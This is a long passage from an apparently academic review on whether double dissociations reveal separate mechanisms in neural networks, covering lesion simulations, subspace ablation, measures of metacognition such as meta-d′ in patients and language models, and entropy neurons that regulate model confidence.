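where h_j(P) is the activity of hidden unit j and w_ij is the weight of its connection to the output unit. The output counts as a correct 1 if the total is above 2.2, and as a correct 0 if it is below −2.2. Training pushes the totals beyond these thresholds. It does so faster for rule strings, because a weight change that helps one of them usually helps the others, while exceptions pull the weights in a different direction. By the end of training, the totals for rule strings are further from the thresholds. Damage then shrinks all totals towards zero, and those for exceptions cross the thresholds first.

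This account assumes that each connection contributes only a little to the total. In a small network, a single contribution can be larger than the whole sum because others cancel it. For example, contributions of 5, −4 and 2 add up to 3, which is enough for a correct output of 1, but removing the 5 leaves −2 and causes an error. The strings the network gets wrong then depend on which connection was removed. Bullinaria found many such oversized contributions in a network with 30 hidden units and very few in one with 100. He estimates that a network needs tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before these effects stop mattering.

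Large size therefore makes accidental double dissociations unlikely, but random damage to units or connections still produces a single dissociation in a large network without separate parts, because exceptions are harder. Language models are far larger than any of these networks, so random damage is unlikely to give them an accidental double dissociation. But ablating F produces a single dissociation, which can occur without separate parts even in a large network. The ablation also isn't random damage, since researchers choose F for its effect.

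### Abstract and concrete words

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion with a network that reads words. Two patients had shown a double dissociation in reading. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. One explanation is that people store the meanings of abstract and concrete words separately.

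Plaut's network represents each meaning as a pattern of semantic features and has no such stores. In this design, which Plaut and Shallice had developed earlier, abstract words have fewer features than concrete ones. The letters of a word activate a rough version of its meaning through a layer of hidden units. A loop through a group of clean-up units then pulls this version towards the nearest meaning the network has learned.

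Damage to the connections from the letters to the hidden units mainly impaired performance on abstract words, while damage to the connections into the clean-up units mainly impaired performance on concrete words. The network uses both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but it relies more on the clean-up loop for concrete words, which have richer meanings, and more on the direct connections for abstract words. Glymour's analysis does not rule out this arrangement.

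Plaut's other result is a bigger problem for the standard inference. Damage at the two sites produced opposite deficits only on average, and random damage at either site alone could produce either deficit. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tested whether this also happens in a simpler network that connects letters directly to meanings, without hidden or clean-up units. They trained it from ten different starting points on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words. They then made ten copies of each trained version, giving 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random.

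Removing connections between letters and meanings usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some simulated patients were worse on concrete words. Removing connections among the units for meaning disproportionately impaired only concrete words. Malharin and colleagues thus reproduced opposite deficits only at the first site. But they set no minimum for the difference between the two kinds of word, so a patient with nearly equal errors on both still counts as having one of the deficits. A test on the size of the difference, like the one Crawford and Garthwaite require for patients, would probably exclude some of these cases.

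Bullinaria sees no conflict between Plaut's results and his own. He accepts that Plaut's two sites are not conventional modules, but says they contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, so opposite average deficits are to be expected. The only disagreement, he says, is about whether to call the sites modules, and he would prefer to avoid the word. He is right about the average deficits. In the terms used for feature F, the two sites have selective effects without being separate components. His reply does not explain how damage to a single site can produce opposite deficits, although his point about small networks may. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so losing a few connections could have had large and arbitrary effects.

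### Frequency as a hidden cause

Bullinaria also discusses a result that seems to contradict him more directly. Marchman reported in 1993 that damage to a network trained on the English past tense impaired regular verbs more than irregular ones. But the irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often as the regular ones during training. Bullinaria attributes the result to this difference in frequency, because frequent practice moves an item away from the thresholds just as regularity does.

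He tested this by training networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, varying how often the irregular ones appeared. By adjusting the frequency ratio, he could make either kind of item more vulnerable to damage than the other. At a ratio of about 30 he obtained a full crossover, in which one damaged network did better on regular items and another did better on irregular ones. The networks were large enough that the crossover was not an artefact of small size, so it is a real exception to the 1995 conclusion.

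The result required careful balancing, because frequency and regularity had to protect items at different rates as damage increased, and one network had to lose hidden units while the other lost connections. The second condition reconciles the result with the argument that a single resource can't produce a crossover. That argument depends on ranking all damage on one scale, from mild to severe, and two kinds of damage need not share a scale. Researchers who compare features F and G should therefore ablate both in the same way. If they set F to zero and patch G, an apparent crossover may come from the difference in method.

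Bullinaria argues that language naturally produces something like the simulation's balance between frequency and regularity, because irregular words tend to become regular or die out unless people use them often.

### Many injuries to the same network

Juola and Plunkett trained a network with 200 hidden units to form noun plurals and past-tense verbs, then damaged it 1,065 times, each time removing a different random 3% of its connections. The effects varied widely, even though the severity was the same every time. In some cases the network kept most of its irregular nouns and lost many regular verbs, and in others the pattern was reversed.

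Juola and Plunkett report these extremes as percentages of the undamaged network's performance in each category. That network had only 26 irregular nouns to learn and got 20 right, so one noun moves the irregular score by five percentage points. They also chose the earliest stage at which the network had seen all the training words, when it made the most errors and they expected it to be most sensitive to damage. They point to pairs of cases at opposite corners of a plot but don't report how many pairs would pass a fixed test for dissociation.

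*Stochastic double dissociations in distributed models of semantic memory* (1999) reports a related simulation that applied 1,000 random lesions to each network. On average, the lesions produced a double dissociation between knowledge of living and non-living things only if the network had a modular structure and the two kinds of knowledge relied on its parts to different degrees. But by picking out rare lesions, the researchers could find double dissociations in both of the networks they tested, so selected single cases did not distinguish modular networks from distributed ones. This is a further reason to compare the effect of F with the effects of many random features.

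### When dissociations follow what a network has learned

Some of these apparent false positives might reflect specialisation that arose in training. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, checked this by working out what individual hidden units responded to and then ablating them one at a time. They trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, on Bullinaria and Chater's task of copying strings with exceptions. In an average network, there were 4.75 units whose removal left performance better on rule strings than on exceptions, and 3.90 whose removal did the reverse. Removing any of the other units caused no errors or about equal errors on both.

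In the network that Medler and colleagues describe in detail, ten units each responded to a single digit of the input, and removing one of these usually impaired performance on rule strings more than on exceptions. Three others responded to the patterns that mark an exception, and removing any one of them impaired performance on exceptions more. The last three had no recognisable role, and the network did about as well without them. Across units, a measure of specialisation accounted for 78% of the variation in the number of errors. In this network, at least, the double dissociations followed an organisation that training had produced, so they were not pure accidents.

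But the behaviour of the damaged networks was not a reliable guide to what each unit did. Medler and colleagues trained another network to classify logic problems. Removing one hidden unit, H5, made it fail on all the "if … then" problems and no others, while removing another, H6, made it fail on all the "not both … and" problems and no others. In the intact network, however, H5 responded to both kinds of problem, and only H6 was specific to one. A researcher with only the double dissociation would have described H5 too narrowly. Ablation shows which functions fail without a unit, but the unit may also contribute to functions that survive its loss because other units can compensate.

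### Ablating subspaces instead of neurons

All these experiments damage whole units or the connections between them, but a network may separate two functions without giving either its own units. In a hypothetical network, two neurons have activities a + b and a − b, and one task depends on a while another depends on b. Silencing the first neuron impairs both tasks, because neither a nor b can be recovered from a − b alone. But a is half the sum of the two activities, and subtracting it from both neurons leaves b and −b, so only the task that depends on a fails.

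Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) look for this kind of separation in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They multiply a network's activity h, a list with one number per neuron, by a matrix Q to get new coordinates. They divide these into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual block for everything else. Each block corresponds to a subspace, a set of directions in the activity. To ablate the subspace for A, they set its coordinates to zero and multiply by the inverse of Q to convert the result back to neuron activity.

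They allow Q three degrees of freedom. It may only sort whole neurons into blocks, or it may rotate the axes, as in the example of the two neurons, or it may be a general invertible matrix, which can also stretch the axes and tilt them towards one another. They train Q so that a simple linear readout from each block can perform that block's task. Then they ablate each subspace while the network runs on new trials, and measure the result with a double dissociation index:

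$$DDI = \max\big(\min(\Delta_1^{sel}, \Delta_2^{sel}) - \max(\Delta_1^{col}, \Delta_2^{col}),\ 0\big)$$

Here Δ₁^sel and Δ₂^sel are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own subspace is missing, and Δ₁^col and Δ₂^col are the collateral drops when the other task's subspace is missing. The index is above zero only if the smaller of Δ₁^sel and Δ₂^sel exceeds the larger of Δ₁^col and Δ₂^col, so a single dissociation scores zero.

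Saha and colleagues applied the index to recurrent networks, which process a trial step by step and pass their activity from each step to the next. In one task, a network of 256 neurons receives noisy evidence about motion and about colour at the same time. A cue tells it which of the two to judge, and it chooses between two answers. The results are averages over ten networks:

| Ablation | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
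|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Residual | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The intended drops are 0.364 for motion and 0.314 for colour, and the collateral drops are 0.026 and 0.036. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is large for this task, because guessing between two possible answers gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. Only the general matrices produced an index this large. When Q could only sort neurons or rotate the axes, the index stayed near zero.

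Saha and colleagues also tested the effect of removing single directions. For motion and for colour, they found the direction that best predicted the strength of the evidence, and each accounted for over three quarters of the variation in that strength. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network therefore depended little on these directions, even though a probe could read the strength of the evidence from them.

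They also trained networks on 11 tasks at once. One pair of tasks has little in common: *Anti* requires a response in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and *DM1* requires a report of which of two stimuli is stronger. Whether single neurons specialise in one of these tasks depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activity. By Saha and colleagues' measure, 74% of neurons specialise with a function called softplus, but only 30% do with tanh. The index for *Anti* and *DM1* was as follows:

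| What Q may do | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Sort neurons by their specialisation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotate the axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any well-behaved linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A researcher who ablated only neurons would conclude that the tanh network has no separate parts for the two tasks, but it does have separate subspaces for them.

### What a dissociation between subspaces supports

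With this much freedom to choose subspaces, the method might produce spurious dissociations. It partly selects for dissociation, because during training Saha and colleagues repeatedly scored each decomposition on a stand-in for the index and kept the best version. Their controls are therefore important. In the motion and colour networks, learned matrices had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random matrices that stretched the activity by the same amounts and 0.010 for matrices trained on shuffled targets. Tasks that share most of their computation did not dissociate either. When Saha and colleagues paired *DM1* with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, or with one that adds irrelevant stimuli, the highest index under any setting was 0.052.

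These results restore the double dissociation as a useful test, since a high index is unlikely to be a false positive in networks like these. But neuropsychologists infer a division of functions from the deficits a stroke happens to cause, whereas Saha and colleagues search for a division first and use ablation to check it. Their subspaces are also spread across the whole population of neurons, so no ordinary injury would remove one selectively. Saha and colleagues note that the classical inference from local damage depends on neighbouring neurons serving the same function. Finding dissociations between subspaces therefore does little to support conclusions drawn from patients, and failing to find them by removing neurons is weak evidence that a network's functions are inseparable.

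A subspace is also less clearly defined than a brain area or a hidden unit. If the axes are at right angles, researchers can remove the motion subspace without deciding how to divide the rest. The motion and colour networks required tilted axes, so the activity researchers removed also depended on where they placed the colour and residual subspaces. The separation is real in the sense that the interventions work, but the network has no single correct set of boundaries.

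Separate subspaces also do not imply separate processes. The network has to weigh noisy evidence over time for both motion and colour, and it may apply the same operations to both kinds of information. Removing the residual lowered performance on each task by about 15 percentage points, which suggests that the two tasks also have some requirements in common.

There is less evidence from language models so far. Saha and colleagues separated grammar and meaning into different subspaces in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but they tested the subspaces by checking which sentences lay close together in each, not by ablating them and measuring which abilities the models lost.

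Feature F is a direction that can involve many neurons, so it is already closer to a subspace than to a neuron. If confidence depends on many directions together, as the motion judgement did, ablating F alone could have little effect even in a model with a separable mechanism for confidence. But the double dissociation index would be a poor way to look for that mechanism. If confidence needs the whole answering computation plus one further stage, as the delayed comparison needs the ordinary comparison plus memory, damage to answering would impair both abilities. The index would then be near zero even if the extra stage were used only for confidence. Researchers who study confidence should therefore report all four effects separately, because the index can be zero for a one-sided pattern, which may be the pattern they are looking for.

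## Impaired confidence with intact performance in people

In some studies of people, damage to the front of the brain, or brief magnetic interference with it, made confidence a worse guide to accuracy but left accuracy unchanged. Ablating F produces the same one-sided pattern. Metacognition, the ability to judge one's own performance, is difficult to measure because most measures of it also change when performance changes or when a person becomes more cautious.

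### Why the raw link between confidence and accuracy misleads

The simplest measure is phi, the correlation between being right and being confident. Suppose a person makes 1,000 choices between two options and gets 841 right, with high confidence in 500 of the right answers and 23 of the wrong ones. Phi is then 0.33. Suppose the person then becomes more cautious and reports high confidence only when the evidence is very strong, giving 159 confident right answers and one confident wrong one. Phi falls to 0.18, although the person has the same evidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe an extreme case, someone too shy to report high confidence on any trial. That person's ratings would carry no information, however good their insight.

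AUROC avoids this problem because it depends on how confidence ranks the answers, not on how high confidence is overall. But it still depends on performance. Someone who guesses on every trial gets half the answers right by luck and, however good their insight, can't tell which guesses were lucky. Harder tasks involve more guessing, so AUROC falls even if the person judges the available evidence as well as ever. If an ablation lowered both accuracy and AUROC, the drop in accuracy might explain the drop in AUROC.

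### d′, meta-d′ and their ratio

Signal detection theory offers a way to correct for performance. It assumes that each trial gives the person a single quantity of evidence, x, which varies at random around −d′/2 when the correct answer is "left" and around +d′/2 when it is "right". The variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The person answers "right" when x is above some threshold. The distance between the two averages, d′, measures how well the person can tell the two cases apart:

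$$d' = z(H) - z(FA)$$

H is the share of "right" responses when "right" is correct, FA is the share of "right" responses when "left" is correct, and z converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. If H is 84% and FA is 16%, the z values are 1 and −1, so d′ is 2. Under these assumptions, d′ doesn't change if the person starts to favour one of the answers.

The same model also describes confidence if the person reports high confidence whenever x is far enough from the threshold. For any d′, it then predicts how often an ideal judge, who uses all the evidence, would be confident when right and when wrong. In *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, Maniscalco and Lau (2012) work backwards from a person's ratings to the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce them, which they call meta-d′.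 The ratio meta-d′/d′ is 1 for an ideal judge. A ratio of 0.7 means 30% of the evidence behind the choices is missing from the confidence ratings.

Two invented people, Ana and Ben, each make 1,000 choices and report high confidence 523 times:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 841 | 841 |
| High confidence when right | 500 (59%) | 472 (56%) |
| High confidence when wrong | 23 (14%) | 51 (32%) |
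| d′ | 2 | 2 |
| meta-d′ | 2 | 1 |
| Ratio | 1 | 0.5 |

Ana's percentages match those of an ideal judge with a d′ of 2, and Ben's match those of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1, who would get only 69% of the answers right. If Ben had scored 69%, the same percentages would have given a ratio of 1 and no sign of poor self-assessment, so the confidence data alone cannot show a deficit.

### What the ratio still picks up

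The correction is exact only if the model is true. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, tested it on a public collection of confidence experiments with 6,912 participants and found that no current measure was independent of performance. The ratio fell slightly, by 0.08 for each unit increase in d′. The difference meta-d′ − d′, which some researchers use instead, fell by 0.17 per unit, and Guggenmos advises against it. Simulations suggest that random noise in the ratings themselves could explain why the ratio depends on performance, because such noise makes the ratio drop towards zero when performance is near chance and decline slowly when performance is high. Estimates for individuals can also be extreme. Even among people with at least 400 trials, 2.4% had negative ratios and 4% had ratios above 1.5.

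*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures. Many depended strongly on task performance but only weakly on a general tendency towards high or low confidence. Most also gave inconsistent results when the same people were tested in another session. To check that the measures respond to real changes, Rahnev deliberately corrupted the data, lowering confidence by one point on some correct trials and raising it by one point on some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, and in one dataset, corrupting 2% of trials reduced average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. With 50 trials, an effect of this size was about a third as large as a measure's ordinary fluctuation, averaged over the 17 measures. The two were equal at about 400 trials.

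Since no formula fully removes the effect of performance, the safest course is to compare groups whose performance is already equal.

### Patients with prefrontal damage

*Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven patients who had lost tissue at the front of the prefrontal cortex with 11 patients who had temporal-lobe damage and 19 healthy people. All the patients had undergone surgery for tumours or epilepsy at least six months earlier.

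In the perceptual task, participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. One circle always had 50 dots. A staircase procedure adjusted the number in the other, making the difference one dot smaller after two correct answers in a row and one dot larger after each error. In the memory task, participants studied 50 words, then saw pairs of words, chose the one they had studied and rated their confidence in the same way. Each task had 200 trials.

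| | Prefrontal patients | Temporal-lobe patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: accuracy | 65.9% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| Perception: mean confidence | 3.91 | 3.83 | 4.15 |
| Perception: meta-d′/d′ | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Memory: meta-d′/d′ | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

Because the staircase kept perceptual accuracy similar across groups, equal accuracy isn't evidence that the prefrontal patients saw as well as everyone else. Patients with a perceptual deficit would have needed easier trials, with a larger difference in dots. The average difference was 3.70 for the prefrontal patients and 3.48 for healthy people, and the gap was not significant. Memory had no staircase, but accuracy there did not differ significantly between the groups either. The prefrontal patients were about as confident overall as the others, which rules out a general loss of confidence, but their confidence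 in the dot task was less closely tied to whether they were right.

Fleming and colleagues also tested directly whether the gap between prefrontal patients and healthy people was larger for perception than for memory, and it was (p = 0.010). Crawford and Garthwaite require this kind of direct test of the difference for single cases. It is less certain that the deficit depends on where the damage was, because the comparison with temporal-lobe patients on perception alone gave p = 0.059 in one test and p = 0.044 in another.

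The result contains two dissociations. The first, between perceptual choices and confidence in them, parallels feature F. The second, between confidence about perception and confidence about memory, suggests that people don't have one general monitor for all their judgements. But Fleming and colleagues point out that this is still a single dissociation, so perceptual confidence may simply be more demanding. They think this unlikely because both tasks required the same kind of rating after the same kind of choice. However, healthy people had a lower ratio for perception than for memory (0.88 against 1.09), as would be expected if perceptual confidence were more demanding. A second group of patients with the opposite deficit would settle the question. Earlier work had found altered confidence about memory, with memory itself intact, after parietal damage, but no one had tested such patients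 on both tasks.

The sample is also small, and several of the seven lesions extended into neighbouring areas and the connections beneath them.

### Magnetic stimulation of healthy people

Transcranial magnetic stimulation avoids some of these problems because researchers can test the same healthy person before and after stimulation. A rapid series of magnetic pulses through the skull is thought to suppress activity in the area below for up to 20 minutes. In 2010 Rounis and colleagues stimulated the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain in 20 people. This region is next to the one in the lesion study. The participants saw a square and a diamond for a fraction of a second, reported which shape was on which side, and rated how clearly they had seen them. A staircase procedure adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy near 75%. Compared with sham stimulation, real stimulation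 lowered meta-d′ − d′ by 0.4 and left accuracy unchanged.

Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, failed to replicate this. Prefrontal stimulation often makes the face twitch, so people can easily tell it from a sham. They therefore replaced the sham with real stimulation of the top of the head. Their first experiment divided 90 people into five groups. After exclusions, the prefrontal and control groups had 12 people each, and the change in metacognition (meta-d′ − d′) differed by 0.06 in favor of the prefrontal group. In a second experiment, 17 usable participants received prefrontal stimulation. Three got worse by at least the average effect in the 2010 study, four improved by at least that much, and ten changed less.

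The dispute that followed was mainly about the exclusions. Bor and colleagues left out anyone whose hit or false-alarm rate, for the choices or the confidence ratings, was below 5% or above 95%. Near these limits, small changes in behaviour produce large changes in z. A rise from 95% to 99% moves z by 0.68, compared with 0.10 for a rise from 50% to 54%. (A language model that was highly confident on nearly every question would cause the same problem.) This rule would have excluded 13 of the 20 people in the 2010 study. When Bor and colleagues put their own excluded participants back, they found a significant difference between the prefrontal and control groups, but it came more from an unexplained improvement of 0.45 in the control group than from the decline of 0.29 in the prefrontal group.

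Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, replied with simulations. Maniscalco had also worked on the 2010 study. They simulated the first replication experiment 1,000 times with a real effect and 1,000 times without one. Exclusions hardly changed the rate of false positives, which was 4.6% without them and 4.8% with them. A real effect would have reached significance only 30% of the time without exclusions and 41% with them, so the experiment would probably have missed it either way. They then asked how often an effect would be significant at first and disappear after exclusions, as it had in the replication. This happened in 8.9% of the simulations with a real effect and 2.9% of those without. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a real effect is

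$$\frac{0.089}{0.089 + 0.029} \approx 0.75$$

In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argue that the main reason to exclude extreme meta-d′ values is that they no longer measure metacognition, whatever their effect on the false-positive rate. They also dispute the assumption of even starting odds, because another study had found that prefrontal stimulation improved metacognition. Their strongest point is that the significant result depended on one method of estimating meta-d′. Two other methods found no significant effect even with all participants included (p = 0.66 and 0.65).

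Ruby and colleagues are right that the first replication was too small to be strong evidence against the original finding. But their figure of 75% comes from one measure in one experiment, and an effect that disappears with a different estimation method gives little support to the original finding either. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported by function of the lateral prefrontal cortex* (2020) used a control site in the same people, and its result agrees with the 2010 study. The lesion result remains the clearer example of impaired confidence with matched performance, even though it comes from only seven patients.

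### A second process or a noisier readout

Even if both findings were secure, they would fit two different accounts of confidence. On a first-order account, the evidence x that determines the choice also determines confidence. Damage adds noise between x and the confidence rating, but leaves the choice intact because the choice doesn't depend on that route. On a second-order account, which Fleming and Daw argued for in 2017, a further process estimates whether the choice was right. *Skill and self-knowledge* summarises their model as one in which metacognitive processing is coupled with the processing behind performance but distinct from it.

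The simulations by Ruby and colleagues happen to show that the first account can produce a performance-matched deficit in metacognition. Their simulated people have no second process. Stimulation only worsens the readout of first-order evidence, by adding random noise to x after the choice and before the confidence rating. In the stimulated group, d′ stayed at about 1.7 while meta-d′ fell from 1.56 to 1.17, which lowered the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ from 0.92 to 0.68.

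The two accounts can even make identical predictions. Suppose confidence depends on y, which is x plus noise with a standard deviation of σ:

$$y = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

Dividing y by its standard deviation gives a quantity whose averages are −ρd′/2 and +ρd′/2 and whose correlation with x, for a given stimulus, is ρ. If σ is 1, ρ is about 0.71. Suppose that in a second brain, confidence has its own sample of evidence, with 71% of the signal strength of x and random variation that correlates at 0.71 with that of x. If the confidence thresholds are rescaled to match, every combination of choice and rating has the same probability in both brains, so no number of further trials of this kind could distinguish them. Fleming and Lau describe a two-sample model of this general type from research on memory.

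They also note that meta-d′ cannot distinguish extra noise in the evidence from confidence thresholds that vary from trial to trial. This affects how to interpret the lesion study, because Fleming and colleagues suggest that the damaged area may either represent confidence explicitly or keep the thresholds stable. Keeping the thresholds stable would be specific to confidence but would not involve representing the person's own first-order states, so the patients could have lost a separate component that was not a self-monitor.

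A ratio reliably above 1 would be more informative. A noisy readout can only lose evidence, so confidence that reflects more evidence than the choice did must have another source. The prefrontal patients' average ratio for memory was 1.04, but its 95% interval runs from 0.78 to 1.29, so it isn't reliably above 1. Even a reliable result wouldn't establish self-monitoring, because the extra evidence might come from a second look at the stimulus or arrive too late for the choice. Confidence would then be a partly separate process, but not one that monitors the first. For similar reasons, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask for evidence from inside language models of a second-order process that dissociates from the first-order process.

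In one respect, noise explains the F example less easily than the lesion result. People in the lesion study rated their confidence after choosing, so noise at that later stage could not change their choices. In the F example, the answer and the confidence come from the same token probabilities, so noise could spare the answers only if it was so small that the most probable option usually stayed the same.

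### The same ratio for language models

*Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones by pairing the correct option with each wrong one, in both orders. They measured the model's confidence in its answers either by asking for it or by checking how consistent the answers were over repeated runs. They calculated d′ from the answers, then found the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the confidence ratings. The score is the second value divided by the first, essentially the ratio of meta-d′ to d′.

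Their evidence that this score separates metacognition from ability is that it varies little across datasets. For GPT-3.5 on eight datasets, covering subjects from mathematics to medicine, the standard deviation of the score was less than 1% of its mean, compared with 45% to 70% for calibration error, depending on how they obtained confidence. With simple stated confidence, for example, the score stayed between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight.

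This constancy is less reassuring than it looks, because a score that separates metacognition from ability should be constant only if the model judges itself equally well in every subject. Metacognition can differ sharply between domains, as it did in the prefrontal patients. Wang and colleagues also report less variation than chance alone should have produced, unless the datasets were very large. Rahnev's figures imply that a person's meta-d′ varies by more than a tenth of its value between batches of 400 trials.

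The score did change with the model and the method. Averaged over three ways of obtaining confidence, it was 0.32 for LLaMA2-70B, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4, so the models that performed better also scored higher. They may be better at judging their answers, or the score may still depend on performance, and three models are too few to tell. For GPT-3.5 alone, the score rose from 0.32 when the model simply stated its confidence to 0.60 when confidence was measured by consistency over repeated runs. The score therefore describes a model together with the method used to obtain its confidence, so researchers who compare scores before and after an ablation need to keep the method fixed.

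For the F experiment, the ratio would still be a better measure than calibration error. It should stay roughly the same if ablation raised all confidences without changing their order, and fall if ablation removed information about which answers are wrong. The ratio would also partly correct for any change in accuracy.

Variation in question difficulty is a further confound. Fleming and Lau assume that difficulty stays roughly constant, so that changes in confidence and accuracy from one trial to the next come from noise inside the person. The datasets of Wang and colleagues, like the 1,000 factual questions in the F example, mix easy and hard questions. A model whose confidence depended only on how rare the names in a question are could therefore get a high ratio. Dividing by d′ corrects for how many questions the model gets right, but not for how well the wording indicates which ones are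 hard.

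## Ablating neurons that change confidence but not the answer

The last step of a language model gives every token a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a question has four options with logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The first option then has a probability of 0.61. Doubling the logits raises this to 0.85, and halving them lowers it to 0.43. The first option stays the most probable each time, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order. If the model always gives its most probable option, this scaling can change its calibration without changing its accuracy. A model that is right on 61% of questions with the original logits is perfectly calibrated on them. After doubling, it is overconfident by 24 percentage points.

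People who run language models routinely scale the logits by setting the temperature, a number by which the software divides every logit. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits and could produce the same single dissociation as ablating F, with worse calibration and unchanged accuracy. But the temperature is set outside the model and contains no information about the question, so a dissociation that comes from scaling is no evidence of self-knowledge. It isn't a resource artefact either, because on Shallice's account severe enough damage would impair answering too, whereas no positive factor, however extreme, changes which logit is largest.

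Scaling usually affects discrimination less. With two options, confidence depends only on the difference between the logits, so applying the same factor to every question doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, and the AUROC stays the same. With more options, the ranking can shift a little. For example, logits of 1.5, 0, 0 and 0 give a top probability of 0.60, just below the 0.61 in the first example, but doubling the logits reverses the order, to 0.87 and 0.85. A factor that varied between questions could have a much larger effect, because it could lower confidence specifically on the questions the model tends to get wrong. The link between a scaling mechanism and self-knowledge therefore depends on what determines the factor.

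### How an entropy neuron scales the logits

Some neurons inside language models work much like a temperature setting, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out how in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP block. When its activation is n, it adds n times a fixed vector of output weights, w_out, to the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last block, where only a normalisation step and the output matrix come between the neuron and the logits, so no later block can respond to an ablation.

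Two earlier groups had noticed a few odd neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, which one of the groups, Gurnee and colleagues, had named entropy neurons. These neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly affect any token's logit relative to the others. This is puzzling because training penalises large weights, so the weights of neurons without a function should have shrunk.

In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix, W_U, turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions in the residual stream by how strongly W_U amplifies them. For roughly the last dozen, the amplification is close to zero. They call these directions the effective null space. W_U removes almost all of what a neuron writes there, and entropy neurons write there almost exclusively.

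They still influence the output through LayerNorm, the normalisation step just before the matrix. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$LN(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{Var(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

Here m(x) is the mean, ε is a tiny constant, and γ and β are a learned scale and offset. Adding a component in a null direction increases the vector's standard deviation, so LayerNorm divides everything else in the vector by a larger number. Suppose that, after subtracting the mean, the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and the neuron adds a component of length 4 at right angles to it. The whole vector now has length 5, so after normalisation the part that affects the logits is 3/5 as large as it would be without the neuron. Ignoring the offset, logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0 become 1.2, 0.6, 0 and 0, and the top probability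 falls from 0.61 to 0.46.

In practice the scaling is only approximate, because the null directions have a small effect on the logits and β adds a constant that doesn't shrink with the rest. (LLaMA2's normalisation has no such offset.) When Stolfo and colleagues ablated final-layer neurons of LLaMA2 7B over 4,000 tokens, they found a group whose ablation changed the entropy of the output but seldom the most probable token.

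### Tracing the pathway

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues compared what a neuron does in total with what it does when LayerNorm cannot respond to it. They mean-ablated each neuron i, replacing its activation n_i with the average n̄_i, so that the final vector x becomes

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar{n}_i - n_i)\,w_{out}^{(i)}$$

The total effect is the average absolute change in the loss L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

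$$TE(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,L(W_U\,LN(x)) - L(W_U\,LN(x^{-i}))\,\big|$$

The direct effect is the same quantity, except that LayerNorm divides the ablated vector by the standard deviation of the intact one:

$$DE(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,L(W_U\,LN(x)) - L\Big(W_U\Big(\frac{x^{-i} - m(x^{-i})}{\sqrt{Var(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta\Big)\Big)\Big|$$

The share of the effect that depends on LayerNorm's rescaling is 1 − DE/TE. If a neuron had a total effect (TE) of 0.10 and a direct effect (DE) of 0.02, that share would be 80%.

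Stolfo and colleagues measured the total and direct effects of ablating six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, using 25,600 tokens of web text. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons but differed substantially for the entropy neurons, where the direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total.

They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, though their strength varied. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect must occur through another mechanism. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may be one reason for such differences. A small Pythia model trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than an otherwise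 identical version trained without it.

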